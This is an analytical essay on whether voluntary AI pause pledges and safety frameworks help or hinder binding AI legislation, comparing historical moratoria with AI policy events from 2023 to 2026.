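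Companies might therefore be able to make pledges without doing as much harm to the case for a law, if people had accurate information about what the pledges would achieve. But nobody can state the size of a reciprocal pledge's effect plainly, as the researchers could for the nudge. A company also has less reason than a researcher to tell people how little its own promise is likely to deliver.

None of these experiments concerned AI, and the effect could be weaker or stronger for an AI pause. A carbon tax costs voters money directly, while a pause would first cost a few rich companies, so voters may be less eager for an excuse to avoid a pause. People may also trust a government nudge more than a promise from an AI company. But voters know much less about AI than about energy bills, so they may find it harder to notice that a pledge is weak.

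Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to read about a reciprocal pledge, a risk-triggered pledge or no pledge, and then asking whether they support a bill to pause AI. Adding a version in which all the leading developers had signed would show whether the industry-wide effect carries over. The experiment would measure only public demand, one of the five routes.

### How a pledge can help a law pass

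A pledge can also make a law more likely, for example by showing that a measure is feasible. Before October 2026, a developer could have told Congress that embedding evaluators would be unworkable because it would threaten the developer's secrets. That argument is much harder to make now that METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic and published their findings. OpenAI's temporary halt to part of its training also shows that a leading developer can stop some work and restart it without collapsing.

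Voluntary measures can also reveal how much compliance costs. Companies tend to warn legislators that new rules will be ruinous, and legislators often can't check. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon mentions that pollution may be a sign of wider inefficiency, in which case a company could cut its emissions and its costs together. If companies adopt a measure voluntarily and remain profitable, a law requiring it is unlikely to ruin them. But companies volunteer for the cheapest measures first, so Anthropic's 14-day wait is weak evidence of what a 90-day wait would cost.

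A company that has accepted a restriction has a reason to want its rivals to face it too. This can split an industry that would otherwise unite against regulation. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) sets out conditions under which companies will seek stricter standards for their own products. Using evidence from health and safety rules, it argues that they can obtain those standards by choosing which scientific information to give regulators. AI developers have the same opportunity because they hold most of the evidence about their own models. Their support for regulation could make a strong law possible, or it could produce one that suits them.

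A reciprocal pledge should give a company more reason to support a law requiring pauses than a risk-triggered pledge does. A company that would really pause if its rivals did should welcome a law that makes them all pause, because the law removes the risk of stopping alone. It would still worry about foreign competitors, but a domestic law would meet a large part of its condition. If a company that has made a reciprocal pledge opposes every bill that would bind its rivals, legislators have good reason to doubt the pledge.

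Pledges can also serve as drafts for legislation. A legislature regulating a new technology has to define thresholds, tests and reporting duties, and a published safety framework contains wording that engineers have already tried to apply. Adapting that wording saves time, and the engineers' experience with it reveals problems in advance. For instance, a law that relied only on quick tests of biological knowledge would have produced the same ambiguous results that Anthropic got.

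When legislators copy a company's pledge into law, the law can end up too weak. Such a law is an improvement, even if the pledge is modest, when legislators would otherwise have passed nothing, but it gives the public weaker protection when they would have written something stricter. A company can influence the outcome by asking for a law that goes beyond its own promises, both in public essays and in the committee rooms where legislators negotiate the text.

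## Voluntary and ordered moratoria in science, weapons and industry

Scientists, governments and companies have held back risky work before, by agreement or under orders. These cases show what happened to binding rules afterwards, which economic models and survey experiments can only suggest.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces, making recombinant DNA. They often grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some feared they might create a new disease by accident. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already stopped one of his group's experiments. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, rapid breakthroughs soon overtook that pause.

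In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. They did not make their own deferral conditional on others joining. One type of experiment would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into a form that could copy itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories acknowledged that they were worried about potential risks, with little experimental evidence either way.

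Nobody was responsible for checking that scientists followed the recombinant DNA moratorium. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, mentions a supplier of DNA-cutting enzymes that enclosed a notice telling buyers not to use them for the deferred experiments. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that the moratorium was "universally observed". Berg is not a neutral source, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account.

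The moratorium ended after seven months, in February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

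The guidelines at first bound only researchers funded by NIH. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies then adopted them for the work they funded and that most companies complied voluntarily. NIH also showed that it would punish violations. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without permission. LeRoy Walters writes in his foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, that the penalties affected Cline's existing grants and his ability to win new ones.

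### Did the scientists head off a law?

Congress tried to go further. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson counts 12 bills in the 1977–78 Congress. Some would have set up licensing, and at least one would have halted all the research until the government had assessed the risk. Two major bills cleared their committees, but neither reached the floor.

Berg writes that "restrictive national legislation was avoided" and that scientists benefited in the long run from their openness and prudence. *Pathogen Security* says more bluntly, "By being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation." If that is right, this is a clear case of self-restraint preventing a law.

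According to Time's *Doomsday*, the scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public, but newspapers responded with scare headlines. Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing two months later, and all 12 bills came after the NIH guidelines had taken effect. The moratorium may therefore have drawn legislators' attention to a risk they would otherwise have missed.

Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for a House subcommittee, writes that many amendments about minor procedures also slowed the bills until they perhaps stopped through inertia. Legislators disagreed, too, about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Kennedy defended local governments' right to set stricter rules, while the main House bill had a strong override clause. Universities lobbied for the override and environmental groups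 against it.

Scientists also lobbied against the bills. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* describes an intensive effort against the strictest provisions, particularly Kennedy's, by researchers including some who had first raised the alarm. New findings had convinced them they could do the work safely. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 delegates at a June 1977 conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. Fredrickson writes that legislators' enthusiasm gradually cooled after such appeals. The earlier moratorium probably made the scientists more credible when they said the danger was smaller than they had thought, but the moratorium alone had not stopped Congress from considering legislation.

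The guidelines probably did more to make a law seem unnecessary. Zimmerman notes that nobody disputed using the NIH guidelines as the bills' safety standards. The compromise bill he describes would mainly have extended them to everyone for two years, with a civil fine of $5,000. The guidelines already covered most of the research, so Congress left a fairly small gap by not passing a law. The administration then narrowed that gap by having regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration use their existing powers over companies.

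Some legislators did pass binding rules. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend some of their research while a citizens' board studied the question, and in February 1977 the city council adopted an ordinance slightly stricter than the guidelines.

The feared diseases never appeared, and NIH relaxed most of the rules within a few years. Walters estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most.

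As in AI, the people calling for this pause were leading the field, which made some outsiders suspicious. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote a Swiss biologist who had heard a European colleague complain that the Americans had obtained the first interesting results and were now setting up a "closed shop" that stopped others from catching up. Critics of Anthropic make much the same accusation. The main difference is that nearly every laboratory depended on federal grants, so NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law, whereas frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers.

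### Risky research on viruses

By late 2011, two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, which scientists treat as a good model for how flu spreads in mammals, including people. On 20 December, the US government asked the journals Nature and Science to withhold details that could help someone copy the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

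A month later, on 20 January 2012, 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals (Research Professional News' *Researchers agree influenza research moratorium* (2012)). The leaders of both teams signed. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that these leaders had promoted the idea together with the chair of the US biosecurity advisory board and modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium.

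The researchers first wanted time for international discussion, then extended the pause so that governments could review safety conditions. No outside body checked whether laboratories had stopped. By October three of the signatories, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), were arguing for an end in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*. They wrote that some countries had met the conditions and others were close. But those countries had reached different decisions on containment. Canada required the highest level for such viruses, while a Dutch commission accepted a lower one with extra precautions.

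The researchers declared the pause over in January 2013, a year after it began, in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They told colleagues in the United States, and anyone with US funding, to keep waiting until the US government had decided on its rules, which it did the following month. The pause had not settled the safety dispute. Butler (2012), in *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw*, reported fears that an accidental release would become more likely as more laboratories took up the work.

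Less than two years later, in October 2014, the US government ordered its own pause. After safety lapses at federal laboratories, it stopped funding experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that were expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. NIH halted 21 projects at first but later exempted ten. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and required the riskiest proposals to pass a new review before getting federal health funding.

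The government tightened the rules again in 2024 with a policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

| | Researchers' pause, 2012–13 | Funding pause, 2014–17 | Executive order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | The signatories, by their own promise | Federally funded researchers; the government asked others to join | Federally funded researchers |
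| What stopped | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Making flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous or transmissible | Dangerous gain-of-function research on a wider range of organisms |
| What would end it | Discussion, then national safety reviews | A new federal review process | A replacement policy |
| Who checked | Nobody | Funding agencies | Funding agencies |
| What a breach could cost | Reputation | The grant | Up to five years without federal life-science grants |

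The ordered pause of 2014 lasted about three times as long as the voluntary one and covered more viruses, though officials exempted almost half the projects. It ended with a review process, while the researchers' voluntary pause ended with different decisions in different countries. Neither pause bound privately funded laboratories, but the 2025 order directed officials to plan for extending oversight to them.

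This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between a voluntary and an ordered pause, but the two also differed in other ways. The government acted after laboratory accidents in 2014, when there was more pressure to be strict, and it already knew how the voluntary pause had gone. The researchers had stopped partly to give governments time to write rules, so it would be unfair to judge their pause only by its length.

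The pause did not prevent further regulation. In March 2012, while it was in force, the US government announced a policy for reviewing funded research that someone could misuse, and it added stricter rules for H5N1 in 2013. The pause may have made those rules easier to write, because no one was racing to finish experiments before they took effect.

The flu researchers decided for themselves when the reasons for their pause no longer applied, as OpenAI did before releasing Astra in September 2026. But a flu researcher who waited a year mostly lost time and publications, whereas a frontier developer could lose customers and billions of dollars in revenue.

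### Nuclear testing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva. President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing from 31 October, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop too. The moratorium was a reciprocal pledge between governments, made without a treaty.

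Eisenhower had considered appearances as well as safety. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, quotes him telling his advisers in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He thought accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot". A government can evidently make a reciprocal offer partly for publicity and still keep it for years.

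The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons twice in early November 1958, after the American suspension had begun, but Eisenhower chose not to resume testing. At the end of 1959 he declared that the United States was free to test again, but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

With no international inspectors, each government relied on its own instruments, which could detect large explosions in the atmosphere but could not always distinguish small underground ones from earthquakes. The Geneva talks stalled largely over inspections. They had produced no agreement by the time John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

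The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, with a series so large that preparations must have begun while the talks continued. The series included a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) quotes a Soviet statement acknowledging that fallout was harmful, but Soviet leaders considered nuclear war the greater threat. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later but wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. It had lost months by honoring the moratorium, much as a developer would if a rival secretly trained a model during a pause.

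Historians differ somewhat on who wanted to resume nuclear testing. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes weapons establishments pushing hard against the moratorium from the start. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds that British soldiers and atomic scientists did not lobby strongly to resume and that the government was very reluctant to do so. The two accounts are compatible if the pressure came mainly from Washington and Moscow, since one participant can end a reciprocal pause by resuming.

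The collapse made some officials distrust informal promises. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, who led the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed returning to an "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the U.S. State Department's *October 1961*.

In August 1963, less than two years after the collapse, the three governments signed the binding Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. It left underground tests legal, partly because they were the hardest to verify without inspectors. The treaty lasted, though it was narrower than the moratorium, which had covered all tests.

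Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public concern about fallout, which the new tests had made worse, with forcing the governments to negotiate. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 must also have helped. On this account, the moratorium did not prevent the treaty, and its failure may even have increased public demand for one. But the negotiators had spent nearly three years working on a ban while their own governments held off testing, so the pause itself may also have contributed to the treaty.

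The moratorium resembles an AI pause in that it held only as long as each participant believed that stopping served its interests, while a country outside it kept testing. But unlike a training run, a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is visible from other countries, so an AI agreement limited to what outsiders can easily observe would leave out much more than the 1963 treaty did.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

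Responsible Care is a set of principles and codes for managing chemicals safely. The main US trade association for chemical makers, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched it in 1988 (Trellis, *Responsible Care Progress Report 2000*) or 1989 (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Only the association's members had to adopt it. It restrained an industry without pausing anything, so it is a better comparison for safety frameworks than for a moratorium.

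The industry had a strong reason to act after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, because one company's accident could damage every company's reputation. In a chapter for the US National Academies, Nash explains that trade associations impose such codes in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

For its first decade the programme had no outside auditors and no penalties for falling short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether it worked anyway by comparing members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. They used the emissions that US plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by how harmful each chemical was. Their sample included 1,500 companies, and Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution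 problems*, 2002) that they had controlled for plant size and product type.

Members improved, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Companies could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. A later comparison of individual plants found no sign that membership reduced pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants became 7 to 9% more polluting relative to similar plants, while average pollution was falling by about 6% a year.

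These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a public promise and peer pressure are enough to make companies clean up. They do not prove that the programme made companies dirtier, because the companies facing the most criticism may have had both the strongest reason to join and the plants that were hardest to clean up.

Outsiders who tried to check on the programme directly often failed. In *Trust Us, Don't Track Us*, a 1998 survey, campaigners reported that more than 75% of the companies they called did not answer seven basic questions about the chemicals at their plants. The association abolished its public advisory panel in 2000. A former member writes in The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that self-regulation can achieve part of what government regulation would, but not nearly enough.

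In the 2000s the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. This requirement addresses part of King and Lenox's criticism, but their data end too early to show whether it helped. The auditors confirm that a company has procedures for controlling pollution, so a company could pass and still pollute more than its competitors.

Congress continued to pass binding rules in the meantime. It strengthened the Clean Air Act's controls on toxic pollutants in 1990 and gave the government power over security at chemical plants in 2006. It did not overhaul the main chemical safety law, passed in 1976, until 2016. Many environmental bills failed in those years, including some unrelated to chemicals, so Responsible Care may not explain that delay, though the industry's critics could blame it.

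Frontier AI developers also share a reputation, and most of their frameworks let a company claim credit for caution without facing a penalty for a lapse. King and Lenox could measure members' performance only because a 1986 law had forced chemical plants to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined. No law makes AI developers publish a comparable figure for risk, and nobody has yet worked out how to calculate one.

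### What the cases can show about cause

These four cases are famous partly because people argued about them in public. If an industry's promise kept legislators from ever introducing a bill, historians would have no hearings or failed votes to study. The well-known cases may therefore make preventing a law look harder than it is.

Fear also makes it difficult to tell whether a pause leads to a law or prevents one. A frightening experiment or accident makes people in a field more likely to stop and legislators more likely to act. A law that follows a pause may be a response to the same fear, and when no law follows, the fear may have faded, as it did when biologists found that recombinant DNA was safer than they had expected.

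One way around this is to look at Britain, where biologists also joined the 1974 moratorium. In 1978 Britain made it a legal duty to notify the authorities before starting such experiments, so the moratorium cannot have been enough by itself to prevent binding rules. The comparison has its own problems, because British ministers could issue regulations under an existing workplace safety law. Britain had also had a scare in 1973, when smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and two people died.

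These cases can disprove sweeping claims, but they don't show how much a voluntary promise changes the odds of a law. The test ban treaty shows that a binding agreement can still follow a failed reciprocal pause, and the flu research rules show that regulators may keep writing rules while scientists hold back. Only the studies of Responsible Care had a proper comparison group, and they measured pollution, not votes in Congress.

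## Whether AI pledges have displaced AI law since 2023

When frontier developers began publishing safety promises in 2023, people argued about how these would affect legislation. Enough has happened since to check their predictions.

### The argument in 2023

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, spent part of 2023 helping persuade AI companies to adopt safety frameworks. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

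Karnofsky wrote that if everyone had shared his view of the risks, governments would have paused AI worldwide at once, including work on better chips and algorithms. He feared a partial pause that researchers could escape by moving abroad, or that would end in a jump in progress. He thought a US limit on training runs would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement at first. But he opposed an unevenly enforced pause under an executive order that the next president could cancel.

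One argument for safety frameworks was that people who disagreed about how close the danger was could still agree on what would justify stopping. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called such frameworks "pauses done right". He thought they set clear conditions for starting and ending a pause, and that governments could later make the frameworks compulsory.

Siméon Campos, who founded a risk-management nonprofit, objected that Anthropic's policy left out basic parts of risk management, such as a stated level of acceptable risk. He also thought the name "responsible scaling" made the policy sound stronger than it was.

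Karnofsky described the same political danger as his critics. Governments might decide that the frameworks were enough and pass no laws, or they might copy the frameworks into law and stop there. He replied that politicians who strongly supported stricter rules would treat the industry's policies as a minimum, and that without such support, an industry standard that included conditional pauses would still be a major gain. He added that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies imposed on themselves.

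The second half of that reply is less convincing now, because it assumed that conditional pause pledges would remain an industry standard, and Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026.

### How well companies kept their promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and labelling AI-made content. Apple joined in July 2024. None of the eight was a promise to pause. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

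Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the 16 companies' commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

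The scores probably understate what companies did. Missing evidence counted as a failure, but only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. Some of the 16 companies train few models of their own, and Apple had been a signatory for only five months. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all scored at least 60%.

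But a legislator who wants to know whether a pledge has made a law unnecessary has much the same public evidence as Wang and colleagues. That evidence was not enough to conclude that the companies had dealt with the problem. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company gets the same point for a practice it would have adopted anyway.

The next big set of promises came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This risk-triggered pledge covered most of the industry, but each company would set its own thresholds.

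In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, all from these 20 signatories. That was ten months after the deadline, so the other eight companies had apparently published nothing comparable by then. Most of the twelve companies with frameworks had also weakened the promise to stop.

### What legislators copied and what they left out

Hubinger was right that governments would turn company policies into law. In September 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first safety framework, California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, and Illinois has since passed a broadly similar one. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) see a global convergence on such policies and recommend that China require them too.

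In Europe, a code of practice published in July 2025 made frameworks part of the rules. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act, while other companies have to show compliance some other way. The code requires signatories to define risk tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might pass the highest.

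| Voluntary practice | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework | Required | Required | Required of signatories |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within two days for the worst damage to infrastructure, five for serious security breaches |
| Holding back a model that is too dangerous | No such duty; the governor vetoed an earlier bill with one | No such duty; the legislature passed one, but the final law omits it | Signatories promise it, by their own criteria |

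The last row matters most for a pause. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out large models whether or not they were used for something risky. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law after legislators agreed to replace the ban with text closer to the law California had enacted.

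This record fits Karnofsky's second worry well, since both states copied the frameworks and went no further. Majorities in both states voted for a halt clause while the pledges were in force, so the record doesn't show that the pledges persuaded legislators to be lenient. The frameworks may instead have helped the governors by giving them a milder law to sign that still looked like action.

Europe is a partial exception. Developers that sign the code agree to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This commitment to halt otherwise has some legal weight, but developers have a lot of room to decide which risks are acceptable.

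Congress has passed nothing comparable, despite proposals to do so. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026 for a federal framework based on recent and pending state laws, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". It would have extended the state frameworks to the whole country, still without a halt clause.

### The September call to slow down

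The best test so far of whether voluntary restraint displaces law came in the autumn of 2026, when developers called for a slowdown while senators were negotiating a safety bill.

The employees' July letter asked for government help and made no promises. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause" but would like the option of one, with a third party's support. The letter gave Congress a reason to act and did not suggest that the companies could manage alone.

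On September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were again divided over how far a bill should go.

Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 the next morning. Musk endorsed it within about an hour, Altman at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at seven in the evening. Berkowitz (2026) suggested in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. David Sacks suspected instead that the executives wanted a law. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

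President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, but he added that Congress could not impose a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China.

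Johnson's remark is the clearest case of a powerful legislator using the developers' willingness to slow down as a reason not to require it. But he also said their fears were overstated, and China was his second reason. He would very likely have opposed a moratorium even if no chief executive had said anything.

Other legislators proposed stricter rules. Two days after the essay, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that they wanted to include a power to block unsafe models, and that would also override state AI laws. The draft might also let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, was about to introduce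 a kill switch bill. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on that bill, Hawley's safety bill or Sanders' ban.

The election calendar was part of the problem. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterm elections. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties.

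### The White House accord

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported early on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. Later that day, President Trump and the heads of the AI companies met at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord therefore can't have caused the standstill, although legislators already knew the meeting was coming.

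The agreement takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of controls and audits that each company accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
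3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what that means. An auditor could therefore approve every control at a company whose models were too dangerous to release. The reports go to the company's own board, with no stated duty to publish them or send them to the government. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but did not promise to slow down or stop under any conditions.

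The signatories wrote that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps regardless. They gave no date for a law and named no event that would call for one. The steps also do not include a pause, so even if Congress codified them, developers would have no duty to pause.

Trump called the voluntary White House AI safety accord morally binding, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already adopted several of the practices in it.

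The participants immediately disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Basu writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Sacks treated the accord as mission accomplished. The text is compatible with both views, but Sacks spoke for the side that could veto a law.

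After the lunch, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" to reporters and committed to no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). A critic of pledges would have predicted that he would use the accord in much this way.

Earlier that day in the Senate, Mark Warner had asked his colleagues to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable technical standards, and given it access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and that he would prefer a role for independent judges. He also wanted a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and brought up the race with China. Roll Call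 does not report him arguing that the companies were already handling the problem.

Senator Brian Schatz, a sponsor of Warner's bill, used AI companies' self-regulation to argue for a law. He asked whether anyone trusted companies heading for the biggest share sales in history to put safety ahead of their market value.

### From October to December

Proposals kept coming after the accord. Warner said he would keep pushing an AI safety bill (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In October, a House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks on the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). These proposals are only weak evidence that the accord didn't satisfy Congress, because drafting a bill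 takes little effort and the legislators who did so already wanted regulation. If the accord had an effect, it was probably on undecided members, and counting proposals would miss it because those members don't draft bills.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. These joint promises could have been a step towards a treaty, but the words "where appropriate" make it easy for signatories to avoid the testing.

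Amodei asked Congress for binding limits at the end of November, and Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. In less than three months, Sacks had dared the companies to slow down by themselves, praised them for a voluntary accord and dismissed a request for a law. Whatever the companies intended, at least one adviser close to the president treated voluntary action as the alternative to legislation.

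By early December Congress had passed none of the bills.

### A campaign that asked for a pledge and then for an order

Stop the AI Race, a protest campaign in San Francisco, sought both pledges and legislation within a few months. At marches in March and July 2026, it asked each chief executive to "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same.

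*Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) estimates that the July crowd was in the low hundreds. Sloan joined because the campaign had an actual objective that companies could conceivably meet. He sees the same spirit in Anthropic's June pledge, though "encumbered by a few extra clauses". The organisers were less satisfied with the pledge's use of the word "expect".

In September, the campaign organised a march to City Hall after Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown and the federal government had not responded. The campaign wanted the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in San Francisco. A city order would probably have had little effect on training, since developers train their models in data centres elsewhere.

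The campaign first targeted the companies, but the executives' call for a slowdown led it to turn to a government within days. The campaign is one small group, so its shift is only weak evidence against the worry that pledges draw campaigners away from legislators.

### Why there is no federal pause law

A pledge can do little to displace a law that was already unlikely to pass. If the chance of Congress passing a pause law by January was 2% in early September, the accord could have lowered it by at most two percentage points. A milder law with a power to block unsafe models probably had better odds, so the accord could have reduced its chances by more. The accord could also do more damage in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers.

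The White House's opposition explains the lack of any federal AI law in 2026 better than that year's pledges do, and it predates them. In July 2025 the administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The White House (2026) later proposed a national framework that would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws.

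Legislators in California, New York and Illinois heard the same promises from the same companies as Congress did, but they still passed AI laws. Pledges alone therefore can't explain why Congress didn't. The comparison is imperfect because Democrats run all three states, which makes it hard to separate the president's influence from his party's.

Lobbying explains the lack of halt clauses in the California and New York laws better than opposition in Washington does, because companies fought the California bill openly and the governors were the ones who gave way. The industry has also spent money on elections. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's law. This opposition is hard to reconcile with the view that the industry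 relied on pledges to keep regulation away.

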